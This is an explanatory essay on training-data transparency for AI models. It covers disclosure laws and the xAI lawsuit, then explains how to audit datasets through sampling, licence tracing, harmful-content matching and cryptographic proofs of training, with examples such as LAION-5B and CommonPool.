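*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted reports about their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public material with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. They settled disagreements by discussion. Companies could then object or supply more information, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

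The average final score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had made others stricter. But some companies had also stopped disclosing some information.

Training data was among the weakest areas. Twelve indicators covered how companies acquired data, including the five largest sources of each kind and the purpose of any synthetic data. Another five covered the data's size, languages and subjects, whether outsiders could access it, and whether anyone could reproduce it.

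| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

Without IBM, the averages fall to 25 and 8 percent. AI21 Labs' scores show that a company can describe its sources extensively without revealing what the resulting data pool is like. No company, not even IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

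The index can't show whether the laws work, because it assessed models current in May 2025, before either law applied. No later edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.

### Trade secrets, free speech and lawsuits

xAI sued California in December 2025 to block AB 2013, arguing that the law compels speech, is too vague, and takes the company's trade secrets without compensation. In its motion, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI called the training data summary that the law requires a "roadmap" for competitors.

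A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge criticised xAI for relying on generalizations and hypotheticals. The judge treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which US courts protect less strongly than political speech. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. Popular AI found no published decision by 28 November. The law remains in force during the appeal, which concerns only temporary relief and so will not settle the constitutional questions.

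California's lawyers reply that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also supports the law, arguing that people need this information to make informed choices as consumers and citizens.

Some facts about training data are valuable to competitors. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to learn how much synthetic text to use, and a rival could save much of that expense by reading the answer in a summary. Processing is expensive too. IBM told Wan and colleagues that data processing accounted for about $4 million of the $10 million it spent on its Granite 3 8B model. But neither law clearly requires developers to publish mixing shares or filter settings. If OpenAI's few paragraphs are enough for California, xAI would reveal little by writing something similar.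 Its objection would be stronger if the state required more, but the law is unclear on whether it does, because its list of topics is explicitly open-ended. At the hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

Developers also have a legal reason to be vague, because a detailed list of sources can help copyright holders sue. Anthropic settled one such case for 1.5 billion dollars. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data (Wu, 2025, *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*). The risk of lawsuits isn't a good reason for the public to accept less disclosure, since one of the EU rule's stated aims is to help rightsholders enforce their rights.

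A rule could require developers to report the synthetic share of their training tokens in bands, such as under 10 percent, 10 to 30, 30 to 60, and above 60. This would be more useful than the present rules and still protect most secrets. Users would at least know whether synthetic text was a small part of the data or most of it, while competitors would learn little about the best mix.

### Would a full list of contents be enough?

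Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that more detail about a dataset's contents would not by itself make developers accountable. A list of contents doesn't show why the developers chose them, and people who can't see the reasons can't easily challenge them. For example, Orr notes that the large AI companies don't reveal how their web crawlers decide which pages to fetch first, though research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Documentation written afterwards also tends to present improvised decisions as if they had been planned.

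Orr is right that a decision can be impossible to see from a dataset's contents alone. Someone who read every page left in C4 would not find the obscenity list used to remove so much African American English. Outsiders discovered that effect without learning anyone's reasons, but they needed the rule and the deleted pages, both of which were available. Reasons matter most for arguing that a developer should have chosen differently. The rule and a sample of what it rejected are more useful for finding out whether a filter does harm, because an explanation may be sincere and still wrong about the filter's effects.

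### Marking synthetic output

Article 50 of the AI Act covers synthetic text when a model produces it, rather than when it is used for training. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. This requirement began to apply in August 2026, and tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

Reliable marks would give developers who scrape the web better evidence of synthetic text than a detector's guess. But copying, rewriting or text extraction can weaken or remove these marks, as with other labels and watermarks, and they won't identify synthetic text that is already online.

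### What a summary can tell a model's users

Suppose a company wants to build a home-canning assistant on GPT-6 Astra. It can learn from the EU summary that the training data includes Common Crawl and material as recent as August 2026, and that three earlier GPT models generated part of it. If OpenAI later announced that GPT-5.4 gave wrong canning times, the company would know to test its assistant for the same error. A website owner can also learn which crawler to block, though blocking it now won't remove the site's pages from a model that has already been trained.

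The company can't learn from the summary whether the model trained on a food-safety agency's guides, how often it saw them, or whether a filter selected polished rewrites over the originals. The summary would be the same whether synthetic text made up 2 percent or 60 percent of the training tokens. If the assistant recommends 20 minutes in boiling water for green beans, the company can't use the summary to trace that advice to a document that OpenAI could remove.

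A "no" about a pool of training data is generally much more informative than a "yes". A truthful "no" to whether the pool contains synthetic data applies to every document in it, while a "yes" doesn't tell a reader whether any particular document is synthetic. Most of the answers that matter for large models are "yes", and even a "no" depends on how the developer read the question. For example, OpenAI ticked "No" for training GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with the model, but "Yes" for interactions with its other products, which include ChatGPT.

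## Auditing a dataset and its records

The writer of a training data summary or provenance record usually benefits if people believe it. An audit checks the claims in it against the dataset's documents and outside evidence.

### The steps of an audit

1. Fix the claim. "The data is high quality" is too vague to fail, but "at most 1 percent of the documents from each source are garbled" can be false. The auditor should define a defect and set the pass mark before reading anything.
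2. Obtain access to the documents, their records and a sample of what the filters rejected. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers also log exceptions for particular data sources, which give an auditor a good place to start. The seller should sign a list of hashes at this point, so that it can't swap documents later.
3. Draw a random sample from each source separately.
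4. Inspect the documents. Reviewers miss things, so the auditor can slip in documents with known defects and count how many the reviewers catch.
5. Compare the records with evidence the seller doesn't control, such as the crawl archive or the author's own licence page. The quiz question about canning beans agreed with the tutorial it came from, so only a tested recipe from elsewhere would expose the error.
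6. Report the results, including what the auditor couldn't check.

Two audits from late 2026 show how to do the last step well. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a well-known archive of time-series datasets, tags every entry with its basis: a source document, a property of the files, the auditor's own inference, or an assumption about how people will use a model. If the sources don't contain an answer, the audit enters "unknown" and notes what is missing. It counts a plausible but unsupported story about a dataset's origin as a defect.

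*Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) audits a synthetic speech dataset and records which population each finding applies to. Its review set has 113 recordings that staff had selected for internal quality checks. A defect rate from those recordings wouldn't apply to the training data, so the auditors never use a count from one population as the denominator for another.

### How many documents to read

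Suppose an auditor reads $n$ random documents and finds no defects. If the true defect rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Documents read, all clean | Defect rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
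| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The size of the pool hardly affects the upper limit on the defect rate, as long as the pool is much larger than the sample, but the reviewers' accuracy does. If reviewers catch only 80 percent of defects and find none in 300 documents, the limit is about 1.25 percent. Finding just three defects in 300 documents raises it to about 2.6 percent, even if the reviewers miss none.

A low defect rate for the whole pool can hide a very bad source. Suppose 1 percent of the documents come from a source with a 60 percent defect rate, like the scanned leaflets in the earlier three-source pool, and the rest are clean. The pool's defect rate is then 0.6 percent. About one in six random samples of 300 documents will contain no defects, and an auditor who draws one of these will correctly report that the pool's rate is below 1 percent.

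A random sample of 200 documents contains only about two from the bad source, but a sample of 50 from that source alone would contain about 30 defects. The estimated defect rate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to reject the source.

The auditor can draw those 50 documents only if each document still has its source label. Without labels, the auditor would have to sample about 5,000 documents at random to get 50 from the bad source, and would still have to recognise them. Sorting the pool by topic or style may help, but it will mix the bad source with good ones that look similar.

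To estimate the rate for the whole pool from separate samples, the auditor weights each source's rate by its share of the documents.

### Tracing licences

The best-known audit of dataset licences is *The Data Provenance Initiative*, first published by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues in 2023. They traced 1,858 text datasets, from 44 popular collections for fine-tuning language models, back through papers, code repositories and hosting sites, looking for a licence that each dataset's creators had given to the data itself. They then compared the results with the labels on three sites.

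| Site | Datasets without a licence label | Datasets with a label | Labels in the wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1,339 (72%) | 519 | 170 (33%) |
| Hugging Face | 1,289 (69%) | 569 | 309 (54%) |
| Papers with Code | 1,299 (70%) | 559 | 81 (14%) |

The often-quoted error rate of more than 50 percent therefore applies to the labels on Hugging Face but not to those on the other two sites. Of the 309 wrong labels on Hugging Face, 122 allowed commercial use although the licence the researchers found did not. For another 175, they found no licence for the data. A common cause was someone copying the licence of the accompanying code.

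Tracing cut the share of datasets without a known licence to about 31 percent. The researchers relied on what each dataset's creators had stated, so they couldn't tell whether the creators had the right to license the text. They also treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competitors, as a non-commercial licence. Whether those terms bind third parties is disputed, and classifying them differently would change some of the counts.

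Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) extended the audit to speech and video in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, and also checked the terms of the sites and models that the data came from.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
| Content under a non-commercial dataset licence | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Content with a non-commercial restriction on a source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |

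The gap between the last two rows is the best argument for comparing records with independent evidence, because every licence field could be correct and the restriction would still be missing from the records. A single restricted source puts a dataset in the last row, so the 99.8 percent doesn't mean that nearly every sentence is restricted. For text, the restriction often comes from the model that generated part of the data. The researchers covered only public datasets and left open whether all of these terms are enforceable.

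#### Labels without licences

Even a correct licence label may not be enough, because licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people reuse work freely only if they pass on the licence text and copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) looked for both in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. Of 1,015 datasets labelled with such a licence, 36 included the full text and only 23 (2.3 percent) also had a copyright notice. Among software applications on GitHub, 74 percent had both.

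The researchers searched for files by name, which found 93.6 percent of the relevant material in a test. Even after correcting for the files this method missed, fewer than 4 percent of datasets would have a licence text. When the file is missing, users have no notice to pass on, but this doesn't mean the owner objects to reuse. Many owners probably just picked a label from a menu. Of the 58 models trained on datasets that had both a licence text and a notice, only 16 kept the notice.

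Jewitt and colleagues could follow only the models whose makers named their training data. Of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, 7.1 percent did.

### Reading multilingual web text

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) showed that auditors can learn a lot from a small sample of each source. Developers had scraped text in hundreds of languages, mostly without anyone reading it. For the study, 51 volunteers read up to 100 random lines from each of 205 language collections in five datasets. They marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, not language at all or, for paired texts, a wrong translation.

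| Dataset | Languages checked | Correct, counting languages equally | Correct, weighted by size | Languages with no correct line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 7 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 0 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 1 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 7 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 0 |

Weighted by size, 99 percent of the OSCAR text was correct, but the samples from seven of its languages contained no correct lines. Those languages are so small that a random sample of the whole dataset would have missed them. If all 100 lines in a random sample from one language are wrong, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that less than 3 percent of that language's text is correct.

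Much of the auditing was quick. A native speaker could read 100 well-formed English lines in less than two minutes, and spotting 100 lines of obvious rubbish was as fast. Volunteers who didn't know the language could spend two hours on a sample, but they could still detect many of the problems.

The researchers deliberately favoured the smallest languages, so the averages don't describe the full datasets. They also asked volunteers to be lenient, which makes the results an upper limit on quality. A line counted as correct if it was real text in the right language. Nobody checked whether the text was true, who wrote it, or whether its author had permitted its use.

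### Looking for rare but serious content

A random sample is unlikely to catch some of the worst problems in a large dataset because they are so rare. LAION-5B was a dataset of 5.8 billion links to images with captions, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to suspected images of child sexual abuse, according to LAION (2024), the non-profit that made the dataset. At that rate, about one link in 5.8 million, an auditor would have to inspect some 17 million random images for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

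LAION withdrew the dataset and repaired it by matching instead of sampling. Two child-protection organisations supplied about 16 million hashes of known images and links, and Stanford supplied more. LAION had already stored a hash of every image in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. It removed 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 from the original report. Many of the other matched links probably no longer worked. The repaired version also leaves out about 65 million other links, so people who clean an old copy by comparing it with the new one can't tell which of the missing links were illegal.

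LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but that is true only for exact matches to images the organisations already knew about. Resizing an image changes its hash, and a new image isn't on any list. Repairing the dataset also didn't change existing models. One older version of Stable Diffusion stayed easily accessible until late August 2024, eight months after LAION withdrew the dataset, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

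#### Personal data in CommonPool

CommonPool, a later dataset, has 12.8 billion images with captions. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined a random thousandth of it, or 12.8 million samples, for personal data. Nobody can look at that many images, so they searched first and read afterwards. Their search for job applications worked like this:

1. Software extracted the text in each image, and a keyword search for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" found 3,634 images that they could download.
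2. The researchers looked at these and kept 805 that showed a legible document and weren't obviously fake.
3. They looked for each applicant online and kept 168 documents that shared at least three details, such as a job title and a graduation year, with a public profile or news article.

Multiplying by 1,000 gives 168,000 such documents in the full dataset. Allowing for sampling error, the researchers estimate between 136,000 and 200,000. The true number is probably higher, because the keywords were mostly English and many real applicants have no public profile.

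The audit also tested CommonPool's own record of face positions, which software uses to blur the faces. Among 139 images that showed faces and had captions or text linking a name with religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, the record missed the face in 20. The researchers estimate that at least 100 million images across the dataset contain faces that the blurring tool missed.

Hong and colleagues had every image's address, but the addresses didn't show who had uploaded the images. Of the 168 job applications, 107 came from two image-hosting domains, and an internet archive had a record of only 70. They also couldn't see the images behind 21.4 percent of the links, because those images could no longer be downloaded in April 2025. Anyone who downloaded the dataset earlier may still have those images.

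### Closed corpora

All these researchers could download the data. For most leading models, outsiders can't, so they can't audit a sample of any size. Music models have the same problem. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) classifies the training data of music systems in a table with 105 rows, and 43 of them describe the data only as undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web.

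Amazon's reports on its own training data show how little outsiders can check. In 2025, the company scanned public web data for images of child sexual abuse before training its models, and sent more than a million reports to the US centre that collects such reports. An official there said Amazon had supplied "very little to almost no information" about where the material came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

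In April, Amazon (2026) told a US senator that people had since reviewed the 1,098,047 flagged items and that 99.6 percent were false alarms. It confirmed 4,376, retracted the other reports, and supplied web addresses where it had them. The public figure had been about 250 times too high for months. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) partly blames the reporting form, where a single ambiguous checkbox made known images in training data look the same as newly generated ones.

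The scanner may have worked reasonably well. Amazon says it scanned billions of items, so it wrongly flagged at most about 0.1 percent of them. When real cases are this rare, even an error rate that low means most flags are false. But only Amazon could discover the mistake or find out how many images the scanner missed, and it hasn't published that number.

### Proving what went into a model

Developers often refuse access to their training data because it is valuable or confidential, so researchers have looked for ways to check claims about the data without making it public.

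#### Checking a training transcript

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), the developer gives a trusted auditor a transcript of the training run, which contains the data in order, the code, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The auditor could repeat the whole run, but that would take as much computation as the original. Repeating a few segments takes less, but a developer can easily evade this check. If a run has 1,000 segments and the developer faked 10 of them, an auditor who repeats 20 at random has only an 18 percent chance of catching the fraud.

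The researchers add a cheaper test for every segment, based on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just been trained on. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they measure

$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on held-out text}-\text{loss on } d.$$

This number should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on $d$ and then slowly fall. If the developer skipped data it claims to have used, the jump is missing. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models, the pattern appeared where expected, and it was clearer in a 1-billion-parameter model than in a much smaller one.

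A dishonest developer might arrange the data so that a false training transcript ends at the right model. To prevent this, the developer has to commit to the random starting point and the order of the data in advance. The checks can add as little as 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training.

Choi and colleagues don't claim that their checks are provably secure. The method would catch a large undisclosed source, but a developer who hides only a few documents, such as one stolen book, will almost certainly go undetected. The method also requires the developer to show the auditor everything, which many developers want to avoid.

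#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a computation gave a certain result without seeing its inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first publishes commitments, which work like sealed envelopes, to the training data and the finished model. A proof then shows that training on that data produced that model. An auditor can later ask questions about the sealed data, such as how many documents come from a particular site, and receive answers with proofs.

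This would be close to ideal, but it doesn't yet work for large language models. Training involves far more steps than answering a question, and the proof must also cover the updates to the model's parameters and the random choice of data. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider proving the full process computationally impractical for such models and instead prove how well a finished model predicts selected texts. The developer commits to the model before the auditor picks the texts, then produces the proof. In tests of the main operations, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

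Such a proof doesn't show what the model was trained on, since different data can produce the same score. It could still help with dataset inference by giving the auditor trustworthy scores from a model that the developer keeps secret, though the verdict would have that method's usual weaknesses. *idSCD* (2026), which looks for traces of datasets inside a model, likewise presents its results as statistical evidence, not proof.

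#### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change, and then sign a statement of what ran there. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this to certify operations such as fine-tuning. As the program loads each document, it updates a running hash that doesn't depend on the order of the documents, since training usually shuffles them. The signed statement links that hash to the finished model.

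Their prototype runs on commercially available Intel and Nvidia chips and adds less than 11 percent overhead to common operations, so it is much closer to practical use than a proof of full training is. But the buyer has to trust the chip makers, and the researchers exclude physical attacks on the hardware, which is a serious gap if the developer being audited owns the machines.

Neither a signature nor a perfect proof of training can show that a dataset's records are true. Someone still has to inspect the documents and compare their records with outside evidence.

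### Who pays, and who is liable

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark made from scanned documents, found that quality control takes far more effort after a dataset is assembled than during assembly, and that if the dataset's makers skip it, the wider community usually won't do it either. Volunteers and academics carried out most of the audits described here.

A commercial audit does not have to be expensive. Suppose a dataset has 200 sources and an auditor reads 50 documents from each, at a minute per document. The audit takes about 167 hours and costs about $10,000 at $60 an hour. If ten buyers each commission their own audit, they pay $100,000 for the same information, so it makes sense for the seller to pay for a single audit.

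But an auditor who depends on sellers for work has a reason to be lenient. Having the buyer pay doesn't solve everything either, since the banks that paid for Clayton's mortgage reviews didn't pass the findings on to investors. A reasonable compromise is for the seller to pay, the buyers to choose the auditor, and both to receive the full report on the same day. Later buyers should get the same report.

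Legal risk tends to fall on whoever uses the data last. Jewitt and colleagues note that in US copyright cases, a developer who relies on fair use must prove it, and that courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licences. A "free to use" label from a stranger is a weak defence if the required licence text was never included.

The makers of a dataset may also deny responsibility. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal, one of the dataset's developers replied that the hosting website was responsible, because the dataset contains only links. Everyone who downloads CommonPool collects the images again from the original sites. Under the EU's data protection law, a company that collects them can have duties of its own, even if it is small and the images were already public. California's privacy law probably wouldn't cover an academic group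 that compiled such a dataset but could cover a large company that used it, although the law exempts much public information.

A contract can move some of this risk back to the seller, for example by requiring the seller to pay for retraining if a licence turns out to be false. Holding an auditor responsible for every defect is harder, because even a careful auditor working at 95 percent confidence will occasionally pass a source that is worse than the limit. An auditor should instead be liable for false statements about the work, such as claiming to have read 50 documents from a source after reading five.

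### Signs of a weak audit

- The seller chose the sample. After the seller has signed the list of hashes, the auditor should pick documents with random numbers that the seller couldn't have predicted.
- The seller removed the failures before the auditor calculated the results. As with the mortgage reviews, the documents that nobody read still have the original defect rate.
- Blank fields count as passes. On Hugging Face, 309 of 1,858 datasets had a wrong licence label, which an audit of this kind could present as an 83 percent pass rate. Of the datasets that had a label, only 46 percent had the right one.
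- The report gives one percentage for the whole pool. OSCAR's 99 percent was no help to anyone who needed one of the seven languages without a correct line.
- All the evidence comes from the seller. A false record can agree perfectly with the seller's other records.
- An automated scan supplies the numbers, and nobody has checked a sample of what it flagged and what it passed. Amazon's count fell from more than a million to 4,376 once people looked at the flagged images.
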